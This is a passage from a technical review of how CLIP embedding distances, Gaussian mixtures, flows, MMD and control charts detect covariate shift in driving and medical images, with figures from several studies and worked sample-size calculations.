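Most of the results so far come from images of new classes. Heng and Soh tested covariate shift directly with ImageNet-CS, their benchmark of six altered versions of ImageNet. They report in their abstract that vision-language models detected these shifts better than traditional supervised methods. They don't name the detection scores there, so the result supports using CLIP for this task but isn't evidence for the Mahalanobis distance in particular.

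### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

Keser and colleagues tested 19 image encoders on street scenes. The encoders came from four families: CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 (both trained on images without labels), and Grounding DINO, an object detector guided by text. There were two reference sets:

- **Cityscapes.** The reference images were the training photographs of this collection from German cities. The shifted images were Cityscapes scenes with synthetic fog, lens flare or raindrops on the lens.
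- **ACDC.** The reference images were clear-weather photographs. The shifted images were real photographs taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. ACDC pairs each of these with a clear-weather photograph of the same place.

All of these are mainly covariate shifts, although the traffic in the paired ACDC photographs can differ.

None of the five scores in the study is exactly the Mahalanobis distance. The closest is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the reference embeddings as a weighted sum of K Gaussians:

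$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

With one Gaussian (K = 1), the mixture ranks images in the same order as the class-free distance. With more, an algorithm fits each Gaussian's mean and covariance without labels. Keser and colleagues chose K separately for each encoder with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. In 512 dimensions, each additional Gaussian adds 131,840 parameters, so it improves the criterion only if it raises the total log-likelihood by more than that number.

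They also tested a more flexible density model, a normalizing flow. This is a neural network g that turns reference embeddings into draws from a standard Gaussian and can be run backwards. The density of a new embedding is then

$$\log p(z)=\log\mathcal N(g(z)\mid 0,I)+\log\left|\det J_g(z)\right|$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of g. If g subtracts the mean and whitens, the determinant is constant and the score is again equivalent to the class-free distance. A trained flow can bend as well as stretch the space, so it can fit shapes that no Gaussian can. But it is no longer training-free.

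The table shows FPR95 for one encoder from each of three families, first with the mixture and then with the flow.

| Shift | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | Grounding DINO SwinB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 57%, 48% | 89%, 83% | 79%, 36% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 18%, 10% | 73%, 54% | 17%, 0% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 43%, 35% | 88%, 80% | 26%, 5% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 20%, 12% | 61%, 35% | 0%, 0% |
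| Real fog | 7%, 7% | 63%, 46% | 16%, 8% |
| Real night | 34%, 16% | 31%, 31% | 10%, 2% |
| Real rain | 27%, 25% | 71%, 58% | 60%, 35% |
| Real snow | 5%, 5% | 49%, 28% | 24%, 4% |

At the FPR95 threshold, CLIP with the mixture missed 5% of the snow photographs and 7% of those in real fog, but more than half of the images with light synthetic fog. Real rain was harder to detect than snow for all three encoders, probably because the ACDC photographs mostly show wet roads after rain rather than falling rain.

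These figures are somewhat optimistic because the table draws on the two best encoders in each family, which Keser and colleagues selected by FPR95 on the shifted images themselves. An operator without foggy images could not choose an encoder that way.

With this CLIP encoder, the flow matched or beat the mixture on every shift. With a larger encoder, ResNet-50x64, the flow was better on six of the eight shifts, but its FPR95 at night was 23%, compared with 13% for the mixture. The flow's extra flexibility usually helped, though the simpler mixture was already good on the shifts that changed the scene most.

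The study also compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, using a Gaussian mixture for both. The table gives the AUROC on two semantic and two covariate shifts.

| OOD images | Kind of shift | CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | Semantic | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic objects | Semantic | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Heavy synthetic fog | Covariate | 0.85 | 0.92 |
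| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | Covariate | 0.85 | 0.94 |

CLIP was better than the ImageNet model at detecting new objects but worse at detecting changes in appearance. An encoder's results on new classes can therefore mislead an operator who wants to detect covariate shift. Not every CLIP encoder had this weakness. On the raindrop images, ResNet-50x64 reached an AUROC of 1.00 and ViT-B/16 reached 0.94.

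A separate encoder is also not always the best monitor. GradNorm, a score based on gradients inside the driving system's own segmentation network, detected the heavy fog and the raindrops with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99, while distance to the nearest neighbours in the same network scored 0.57 and 0.42. The network's response to the images clearly contained information about the weather that the nearest-neighbour distance did not detect. However, GradNorm requires access to the network's internals, which the maker of a driving system may not grant.

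Keser and colleagues also tested whether a density score can pick out high-risk inputs. They used Grounding DINO with a flow, not CLIP, and street scenes from India, which differ from Cityscapes in both objects and appearance. For one of the three segmentation networks they trained on Cityscapes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter most similar to Cityscapes. The score was therefore related to error even among the Indian images, but the gain came from setting aside three quarters of them.

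### When the covariance helps and when it hurts

One of the simpler scores in the study, the cosine similarity between a new embedding and the mean reference embedding, uses no covariance, so comparing it with the mixture gives a rough idea of what the covariance contributes. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the mixture's FPR95 was 10 to 17 points lower on heavy synthetic fog, lens flare, raindrops, and real fog, rain and snow. In real rain, for example, it was 27%, compared with 44% for cosine similarity.

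On night photographs, using a covariance made detection worse for some CLIP encoders instead of helping. With ResNet-101, cosine similarity missed 16% of the night photographs and the mixture missed 39%. With ResNet-50x4, cosine similarity missed 7% and the mixture missed 43%.

One possible explanation is that darkness moves embeddings along directions in which clear-weather images already vary a lot. ResNet-50x4 has 640 dimensions, and if its embeddings were Gaussian, the squared distances of normal images would have a standard deviation of about 36. A shift of two standard deviations along one direction adds only 4 to the squared distance. If that direction has very high variance, the same shift can be large in absolute terms and change the cosine similarity considerably. Errors in the estimated covariance could also be responsible, since the flow had an FPR95 of 34% on the same encoder.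 Fitting a single Gaussian with different amounts of shrinkage would help distinguish the two explanations.

An operator can guard against this by recording the plain distance from the mean alongside the Mahalanobis distance. The two respond to different changes, and both can be computed from the same embedding.

### New imaging devices and new patients

Medical images offer a test closer to the hospital with a new scanner. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, compared nine scores on the embeddings of a small vision transformer trained with labels, so their results do not come from CLIP. Three of their five tests were:

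- **New imaging devices.** The reference set was cell images from MIDOG, and the shifted images came from other devices. This is a covariate shift.
- **Children's chest X-rays.** The reference set was X-rays of adults. Di Salvo and colleagues class this as a covariate shift too, although the patients' anatomy changes as well as the images' appearance.
- **New kinds of skin lesion.** The reference set was 1,535 images of lesions that do not arise from pigment-producing cells, and the OOD images showed lesions that do. This is a semantic shift.

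The table gives the AUROC of five of the scores.

| Score | Labels | New devices | Children's X-rays | New lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Yes | 0.467 | 0.716 | 0.490 |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.574 |
| Autoencoder, squared length of the residual | No | 0.865 | 0.927 | 0.509 |
| Mahalanobis++ | Yes | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.572 |
| MaRS | No | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.592 |

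Mahalanobis++ detected the new devices well, but the highest class probability did slightly worse than chance. This fits the earlier argument that scores that compare classes can miss changes in appearance.

Nearest neighbours scored about 0.02 lower than Mahalanobis++ on each of the first two tests. In the earlier comparison on CLIP, where the OOD data were new classes, the nearest reference image matched or beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The two studies used different encoders and different kinds of shift, so it's unclear which difference reversed the order.

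Di Salvo and colleagues propose MaRS, a method that applies the Mahalanobis distance to a small network's reconstruction errors. It has four steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on the reference embeddings. This network compresses each embedding z to 128 numbers and then produces a reconstruction ẑ from them.
2. Subtract the reconstruction from the embedding to get the residual r = z − ẑ.
3. Estimate the covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the residuals of the reference images.
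4. Score a new image by $r^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}r$.

The autoencoder removes the variation that normal images share, including differences between classes, so the method needs no labels. The method still requires training, though the image encoder stays fixed. The covariance matters more than the autoencoder here. Scoring the same kind of residual by its squared length, which weights every direction equally, reached 0.865 on new devices, compared with 0.934 for MaRS.

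To explain the difference, Di Salvo and colleagues compared the residuals of normal MIDOG images with those of cytology images. More than 90% of the normal variance lay in fewer than a third of the directions. The ratio of cytology to normal deviation was 1.64 times larger in the remaining directions than in these high-variance ones. This supports giving more weight to low-variance directions. But the cytology images differ from the reference set in subject matter, so the analysis doesn't show that a new device also shifts embeddings in those directions.

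The advantage of MaRS over Mahalanobis++ is less certain than its reported statistical significance suggests. The significance test used 15 comparisons from five datasets and three runs, but these are not independent because Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run. MaRS was better on three datasets and slightly worse on the other two, with an average AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.853 for Mahalanobis++. Both methods accepted many OOD images, with an average FPR95 of 43% for MaRS and 44% for Mahalanobis++.

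Mahalanobis++ generally lost accuracy when a larger encoder increased the embeddings from 384 to 768 dimensions, while MaRS changed little. Di Salvo and colleagues attribute this to unreliable covariance estimates in high dimensions. Normalising the embeddings improved Mahalanobis++ but worsened MaRS, apparently because it evened out the variances that MaRS relies on.

*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 to measure the shift from HAM10000, a collection of skin images taken through a dermatoscope, to PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs of skin. Each image's score was its median cosine distance to the ten nearest HAM10000 reference images. The typical score was 2.42 times as large for PAD-UFES-20 images as for held-out HAM10000 images. The ratio was 2.64 when only neighbours with the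 same diagnosis were counted, so a different mix of diagnoses can't account for the whole shift.

A detector can miss individual images even when the ratio of medians is large. The paper's full method gives each image a p-value for how well the reference data support it, and defers images with too little support. The median p-value on PAD-UFES-20 was 0.004 with BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model, and 0.388 with OpenAI's CLIP. With the same settings, the method deferred fewer of the new images when it used OpenAI's model.

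### Ordinary or relative distance?

Based on its formula, the relative distance should miss shifts along directions in which the classes do not differ. Testing this requires fitting both distances to the same reference set and applying them to the same blurred, noisy or restyled images. Neither Keser et al. nor Di Salvo et al. included the relative distance, so their results do not settle the question.

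The MIDOG images would suit such a test because they have so few classes that the relative distance could depend on only one or two of the 384 directions. If a new device moves embeddings mostly along the other directions, the ordinary distance should detect it far better. If the two distances did equally well, the device would have to be moving embeddings along the directions that separate the cell types, which would also be a warning about the classifier. Without this comparison, only the algebra supports preferring the ordinary distance.

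### Does a larger shift always make detection easier?

Heavy synthetic fog was easier to detect than light fog with every encoder in the table of driving results. In that test, the shifted images differed from the normal ones only in fog. When images also show new classes, a change in appearance can make them harder to detect.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such mixed shifts in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that being out-of-distribution (OOD) is a matter of degree, since an "African bush elephant" is technically a new class if the class list contains only "African elephant". Their benchmark, IS-OOD, therefore grades each image separately on how far its subject and its appearance differ from ImageNet.

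They graded the images with CLIP. They wrote captions that varied either the subject or the style, and from these learned a rotation of CLIP's embedding space that puts information about the subject in one half of the coordinates and information about style in the other. Because CLIP aligns images with text, they applied the same rotation to images. An image's semantic shift is its distance to the nearest ImageNet image, measured in the subject coordinates. Its covariate shift is measured the same way in the style coordinates. They divided each scale into eight levels.

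They then tested several detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One set of test images came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. The other was Syn-IS, a set of generated images in a wider range of styles. The table shows how much the AUROC changed, in points out of 100, with each further level of covariate shift.

| Score | ImageNet-21K | Generated images |
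|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | −1.98 | +2.91 |
| Highest class probability | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | −0.46 | +0.72 |
| GradNorm | −0.56 | −0.72 |

On ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance became worse at separating the new images from ImageNet as their appearance changed. Its performance fell by 1.98 points per level, or about 14 points over all eight levels. The performance of the distance to the nearest neighbours fell at a similar rate, by 2.18 points per level. On the generated images, the Mahalanobis distance improved with each level, and by more than any other score in the table.

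Long and colleagues suggest that the two sets cover different ranges of style. The styles in ImageNet-21K resemble those in ImageNet, so a moderate change in style mostly makes it harder for the network to recognise that the subject is new. The generated images include styles such as paper cut-outs, which are so unlike photographs that the style itself stands out.

An example shows how both slopes can arise. Suppose the new subject adds 40 to an image's squared distance when the photograph is clear. A moderate change of appearance might blur the subject, cutting its contribution to 25, and add only 5. The total would fall from 40 to 30, although the image now differs from the reference set in two ways. An extreme style might cut the subject's contribution to 10 but add 60, so the total would rise to 70.

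Long and colleagues consider low sensitivity to covariate shift a strength, because they want detectors to respond to new subjects. For a monitor meant to detect changes in scanners or weather, the steep positive slope of the Mahalanobis distance on the generated images is more encouraging. This evidence is indirect, because the detector did not use CLIP embeddings and no subset isolates a change of style. An image can also only receive a high covariate level if CLIP registers the change, so the scale would make a detector built on CLIP look better than it is.

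### Changes too fine for the encoder

Some changes may barely affect CLIP's embedding. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to look for sensor faults in the image itself: resizing alters fine detail, and encoders tend to act as low-pass filters, which keep broad shapes and discard fine texture and noise.

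Resizing alone can remove most of the noise. CLIP ViT-B/16 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the software first shrinks a photograph of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels by a factor of about 4.6 in each direction. If each new pixel averages the roughly 21 old pixels it replaces, noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls to less than a quarter of its original strength before the encoder runs. Correcting the covariance cannot restore what the resizing removed. Fog, darkness and colour casts remain after resizing because they extend over large areas.

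The method that Viviers and colleagues propose, CovariateFlow, works on the pixels in three steps.

1. Blur the image slightly to get its low-frequency part $x_L$, which contains broad shapes and colours.
2. Subtract the blurred image from the original to get the high-frequency part $x_H$, which contains edges, texture and noise.
3. Use a normalizing flow, trained on reference images, to estimate $\log p(x_H\mid x_L)$, the log-density of the fine detail given the broad picture.

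Conditioning on $x_L$ matters because noise often depends on brightness. The same amount of grain might be normal in a bright part of an image and abnormal in a dark part. The flow has only 945,882 trainable parameters, but an operator has to train it on images from the monitored system.

Flows often give shifted images a higher likelihood than normal ones, just as an embedding can lie unusually close to the mean when normal embeddings form a shell around it. A low likelihood alone is therefore not a reliable sign of shift, so Viviers and colleagues combine the likelihood with a measure of typicality, based on how steeply the likelihood changes when the pixels change.

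The CovariateFlow paper reports that the method accurately detected pure covariate shifts on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, using artificially corrupted copies of the same images as the OOD data. The study concentrates on generative models of images, so it does not establish how much CLIP embeddings would miss on the same corruptions.

Their definition of covariate shift is also narrower than the usual one. It requires the distribution of $x_H$ given $x_L$ to change while the distribution of $x_L$ stays the same. Added sensor noise fits this definition well, but heavy fog does not, because it changes the scene's broad colours and contrast. CovariateFlow and the Mahalanobis distance therefore seem suited to different faults, and a hospital worried about both stain colour and sensor noise might need both methods.

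### New to the reference set or new to CLIP

An image can be new to an operator's reference set even if CLIP's pretraining data contained many like it. Snowy streets are an example, since photographs of snow are common on the internet. CLIP nevertheless separated them from clear-weather streets with an FPR95 of 5%. An encoder that recognises snow can place snowy images in a distinct part of the embedding space, and the distance then measures how far they are from the reference images.

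DINOv2 is a stronger example because, as Keser and colleagues point out, its pretraining data included Cityscapes and ACDC, so it had probably seen many of the test photographs themselves. It was the weakest of the three encoders on seven of the eight shifts in the table. Exposure to the images in pretraining is not enough to explain this poor result, because a smaller DINOv2 encoder from the same family did much better. With a Gaussian mixture, its FPR95 on real fog was 23%, compared with 63% for the large one.

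The distance is harder to predict for a distortion that CLIP has never encountered. The encoder won't necessarily place such an image far from the reference set, and might even place it near the mean. In the extreme case, images can be deliberately altered to defeat detectors built on CLIP embeddings, as Adaloglou and colleagues showed in 2023. Good results on fog and snow therefore don't guarantee that the distance will detect a fault that leaves patterns unlike anything in ordinary photographs. An operator who knows how a camera or scanner tends to fail can test for this by applying those faults to held-out reference images and checking whether their distances change.

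## Where should the alarm be set, and how many images does it need?

An operator usually has to set the distance threshold for an alarm before seeing any shifted images. This takes two separate groups of reference images. The operator computes the means and covariance from the first group, the fitting images, then measures the distances of the second group, the calibration images. If 5% of the calibration images exceed the threshold, about 5% of ordinary new images will raise a false alarm, whatever the shape of the distribution.

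Reusing the fitting images to set the threshold would make it too low. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 fitting images, 5% of those images have squared distances above about 550, but ordinary new images average 1,055. A threshold of 550 would therefore trigger the alarm for nearly all ordinary new images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) set its alarm limits three standard deviations either side of the mean score of the training images. Only 0.3% of Gaussian scores would fall outside these limits, but in a test on CT slices the Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 15% of the normal images. Heavy tails can hardly explain this, since no distribution has more than a ninth of its values (11%) beyond three standard deviations from the mean. The test images probably scored differently from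 the training images.

The calibration images also give each new image a p-value. If n calibration images have scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, then

$$p(z)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(z)\}}{n+1}$$

An image that lies farther out than all 99 calibration images has a p-value of 0.01. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a guarantee that holds on average over all possible calibration sets from one that holds for the operator's own set. An alarm at p ≤ 0.05 has an average false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but the rate for a particular set can be higher. By standard theory, that rate will lie between 1.7% and 10% in 95% of cases with 99 calibration images, and between 3.7% and 6.4% with 999. The paper derives a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds at every threshold at once, so an operator can look at the calibration scores before choosing one.

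*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that faulty images in the calibration set usually push the threshold up. Suppose 3% of the calibration images are faulty and score higher than all the normal ones. A threshold that 5% of the whole set exceeds then flags only about 2% of normal images, and it misses more real shifts. If the faulty images score lower than normal ones, the threshold falls and false alarms become more frequent.

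### A small shift in 512 dimensions

Suppose the embeddings are Gaussian and the operator knows their mean and covariance exactly. The squared distance is then a sum of 512 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so its mean is 512 and its standard deviation is √1,024 = 32.

Suppose a new scanner adds 8 to the average squared distance. A random shifted image outscores a random normal one with probability 0.57, so the AUROC is barely above chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm catches about 8% of the shifted images.

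The average over 400 independent images has a standard error of 32/√400 = 1.6. The same shift of 8 is therefore five standard errors, and a test on the average will almost certainly detect it. To detect an increase of Δ with 90% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator needs roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.64+1.28)\times 32}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

images. The table gives rounded values for three sizes of shift.

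| Added to the average squared distance | AUROC for single images | Images needed in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 140 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2,200 |

Detecting a shift a quarter of the size takes 16 times as many images. The same rule applies when only some of the images change. If one image in ten comes from the new scanner, the average moves by a tenth as much, and the operator needs about 100 times as many images.

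### Wider spread and related images

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* reports that the lengths of real whitened CLIP embeddings vary 8 to 9 times as widely as Gaussian theory predicts for 512 dimensions. An eightfold spread raises the standard deviation of the squared distance from 32 to about 256. The standard error over 400 images becomes 12.8, so a shift of 8 is only 0.6 standard errors. Restoring the margin of five standard errors would take 25,600 images. The 8-to-9-fold figure comes from varied everyday photographs. Tissue patches from one hospital may vary less, so an operator should measure the spread on calibration images.

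With heavy tails, a few extreme images can also dominate the average. Counting the images in the batch that exceed the single-image threshold limits their influence, because each image adds at most one to the count, however far out it lies. In the Gaussian example, the count among 400 images would rise from about 20 to about 33. This is a rise of three standard deviations, compared with five for the average, so counting is somewhat less sensitive.

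Related images reduce the effective sample size. If each slide contributes m patches, and the distances of two patches from one slide have correlation ρ, the variance of the average distance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 400 patches from ten slides and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the batch is equivalent to about 45 independent patches, and the shift of 8 falls to 1.7 standard errors. Taking 4,000 patches from the same ten slides would raise the effective number only to about 50, so the operator needs more slides.

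In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) kept one mammography exam per patient and sampled whole exams. Each exam has four images, and treating them as independent would have produced too many false alarms.

### Other ways to compare two batches

The average distance ignores the direction in which each image moved. If a scanner moves every embedding the same way, the distance of the average embedding is much more sensitive. Let $\bar z$ be the average of n new embeddings. In the Gaussian example, $nD_0^2(\bar z)$ has mean 512 and standard deviation 32 when nothing has changed. If a shared shift adds 8 to each image's squared distance, it adds 8n to this statistic. With 20 images it adds 160, or five standard deviations. Averaging the distances required 400 images to reach the same margin.

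The wide spread of CLIP embeddings also matters less here. With 400 independent images, an eightfold spread raises the standard deviation of the statistic only from 32 to 34. But the reference mean must be accurate. If a fault moves different images in different directions, the movements cancel in $\bar z$, though the average distance would still detect the fault.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two samples more completely. It uses a kernel κ, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones:

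$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,ref}}+\overline{\kappa}_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\overline{\kappa}_{\text{ref,new}},\qquad \kappa(z,z')=e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

Each bar denotes an average over pairs of different images, and σ is a scale usually set from the median distance between images. If the average similarity is 0.40 among reference images, 0.42 among new images and 0.38 between the groups, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.06. To test whether 0.06 is unusually large, the operator pools the images, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes MMD². If 9 of 999 random splits give at least 0.06, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999) = 0.01.

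The operator can also train a classifier to tell reference images from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the rest for testing. Without a shift, its accuracy should be close to 50%. With 200 test images, an accuracy above about 56% would be significant at the 5% level. The classifier can learn which directions matter, but it uses up images and must be trained again for each comparison, even if CLIP's weights stay fixed.

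*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early comparison of such tests on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The simulated shifts included noise, rotation and missing classes. The table gives the share of shifts that three methods detected at the 5% significance level. The first compared the distributions of the probabilities that the monitored classifier assigned to each class. MMD used features from an untrained network.

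| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, one test per class | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Not tested |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The trained classifier was nearly useless with ten images, half of which went to training. The study predates CLIP, so its ranking is mainly of historical interest, but its finding about small batches still applies.

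### How many images medical studies needed

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested the trained classifier on photographs of the retina. They simulated shifts by filling the new batch with a single subgroup, such as patients with other eye diseases. The table shows the detection rate after training on 1,000 images from each side, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

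| New batch contains only | 10 test images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other diseases | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| One sex | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A batch of 100 images was enough to detect some shifts, but 500 were not enough to detect a shift in sex, which human experts cannot see in these photographs either. With 30,000 training images, the detection rate for sex rose to 0.79. A shift to images too poor to interpret was easier to detect, and needed only 100 images from each distribution for training and 50 for the test.

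Two studies of chest X-rays differ more sharply on how many images are needed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied MMD to a combination of image features and classifier outputs. They replaced a growing share of the new sample with male patients. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once male patients had replaced 40% of the new sample. Roschewitz and colleagues also used MMD to detect changes in the proportion of women. They detected 85% of these changes with 250 new images and all of them with 1,000.

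The encoder may account for much of this difference. Kore and colleagues used image features from an autoencoder, while Roschewitz and colleagues used encoders trained without labels to recognise altered versions of the same image. When Roschewitz and colleagues switched to an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, they failed to detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with large samples. None of these studies tested CLIP, so their sample sizes give only a rough range for it.

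Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used MMD on batches of 200 chest X-rays. They reduced image features from two networks to 64 dimensions and altered every new image, for example by blurring it or changing its contrast. The test detected 97% of the shifts, and 90% of the mildest ones. These results fit the earlier arithmetic, because a change to every image is much easier to detect than a change in the proportions of patients.

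### Which images belong in the reference set

The operator's choice of reference images determines which changes can raise an alarm. If the images all come from summer, an ordinary winter caseload may look like a shift. A reference set that moves forward in time adapts to the seasons, but it can hide gradual deterioration. Suppose a failing scanner adds 1 to the average squared distance each month. A comparison with images from two months earlier always shows an increase of 2, whereas a comparison with a fixed set shows an increase of 12 after a year.

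Kore and colleagues used a moving reference set to look for the arrival of COVID-19. They drew 500 images from each of two 30-day periods and left 30 days between them, partly to keep the same patients out of both samples. The test detected the first wave after a delay. Larger samples would have made the test more sensitive, but a small hospital might need months to collect them.

Pooling several sites or scanners can hide a change in their proportions. Suppose a hospital uses two scanners equally, and along one direction their embeddings have means of +3 and −3, each with variance 1. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10. If all the work moves to the first scanner, the average squared distance along this direction is still (1 + 9)/10 = 1, so it doesn't reveal the change. The distance of the average embedding does, because $nD_0^2(\bar z)$ grows by about 0.9 for each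 image.

Koch and colleagues make the same point about subgroups. Every image in the new batch resembles some reference images, so there are no unusual individual images to detect. Fitting a separate mean and covariance for each scanner would help if each image's scanner is recorded.

A sensitive test may detect differences that nobody intended to monitor. Rabanser and colleagues' tests flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a split that researchers generally treat as random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. An operator can look for such differences by comparing two normal periods before monitoring begins.

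### When only the class mix has changed

A changed class mix can raise the average distance as much as a new scanner does. Suppose the average squared distance is 500 for normal tissue and 580 for tumour tissue. If the share of tumour patches rises from 10% to 20%, the overall average rises from 508 to 516, which equals the scanner shift of 8 in the earlier example. Using the distance to the nearest class mean does not necessarily help, because tumour patches may vary more around their own mean.

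Roschewitz and colleagues propose a way to separate the two causes.

1. Test for a shift in both the image features and the monitored classifier's outputs.
2. If either test finds one, estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the reference images to match those proportions, and repeat the tests.

If the difference in features disappears, they attribute it to the class mix. If it remains, they conclude that the images themselves have changed. If the features still differ but a difference in outputs has disappeared, they conclude that both have changed. With 500 new images, they correctly identified 85% of changes in class mix and 89% of changes in imaging device or data source. Cases where both had changed took more data to identify, with 85% correct at 1,000 images.

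Estimating the class proportions is the weakest step, because it assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of error as before. In a simplified example, suppose a classifier labels 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal patches as tumour. If it labels 26% of a new batch as tumour, the estimated tumour share t satisfies 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.26, so t = 20%. Now suppose the true share is still 10%, but a new scanner makes the classifier label 20% of normal patches as tumour. The classifier then labels 27% of the batch as tumour, which gives an estimate of 21%, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the tumour share had doubled. Repeating the feature test can reveal the mistake if the scanner also changes features that the class mix does not affect.

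### Testing every day

A daily test at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year. Even at 0.1%, the chance of at least one in a year is 31% if the tests are independent. In practice they are dependent because they share one calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for p-values. If the threshold is too low by chance, it raises the probability of a false alarm every day until someone replaces it.

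An operator who tests many individual images can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep this rate at or below q, the usual procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iq/m, and flags the images with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this kind of control remains valid despite the dependence between their p-values.

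The procedure needs a large calibration set. To flag a single image out of 1,000 with q = 10%, its p-value must be at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images. If ten images stand out together, each p-value only has to be at most 0.001, which requires at least 999.

For gradual changes, a running total is more useful than a fresh decision each day. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories have long used to keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting changes quickly. One of them, CUSUM (cumulative sum), updates a total from each day's average score $x_i$:

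$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-k)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half the standard deviation of the daily averages. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, commonly four standard deviations. With these values, if the daily average rises by one standard deviation, the total grows by about half a standard deviation a day and passes the limit after roughly nine days. An alarm that waits for a single day more than three standard deviations above normal would take 44 days on average to detect the same rise. A second total, with the signs reversed, catches unusually low distances.

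Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 CT slices a day. Halfway through, they increased the share of wrongly oriented slices from 0–1% to 3–5%. CUSUM, applied to the daily average cosine similarity, detected the change within two days. The three-standard-deviation chart raised one alarm, on day 37, and then returned to normal. When they added children's chest X-rays to a stream of adult ones, CUSUM again reacted quickly, but it had raised several false alarms before the change.

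The operator should measure any method's false-alarm rate on normal data, which takes many batches. Badea and colleagues found one or two false alarms in each set of 30 unaltered batches, close to the 5% they intended. But with two alarms in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 22%.

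## Does a large distance mean the model is wrong about that image?

An alarm on a single image means the image lies unusually far from the reference set. The pathologist who receives the flagged patch will also want to know whether the model's diagnosis is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should also predict the model's errors, and this choice affects which detectors appear to work best.

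### Three views of what to flag

According to Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, few earlier studies included covariate-shifted images of familiar classes. Most that did aimed to accept these images, and a few aimed to flag them all. Averly and Chao propose flagging such an image only if the deployed classifier gets it wrong. Their rule also flags misclassified images from normal conditions and every image of a new class.

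The accuracy a hospital measured on its old scanner may not hold on the new one, so flagging every shifted image gives staff a reason to investigate before they know of any errors. The rule also doesn't depend on the classifier, so one monitor can serve several models, and its alarms mean the same thing after someone retrains a model. However, many alarms will concern correct predictions, and Averly and Chao point out that rejecting those makes the classifier less useful.

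Classifiers often lose a lot of accuracy on shifted images, so an operator who accepts them all also accepts those errors. The argument for accepting them anyway is that their correct labels are on the classifier's list, so a robust enough classifier would get them right. On this view, if a new scanner causes the shift, the remedy is a better model, and alarms should be reserved for images that the model could never label correctly.

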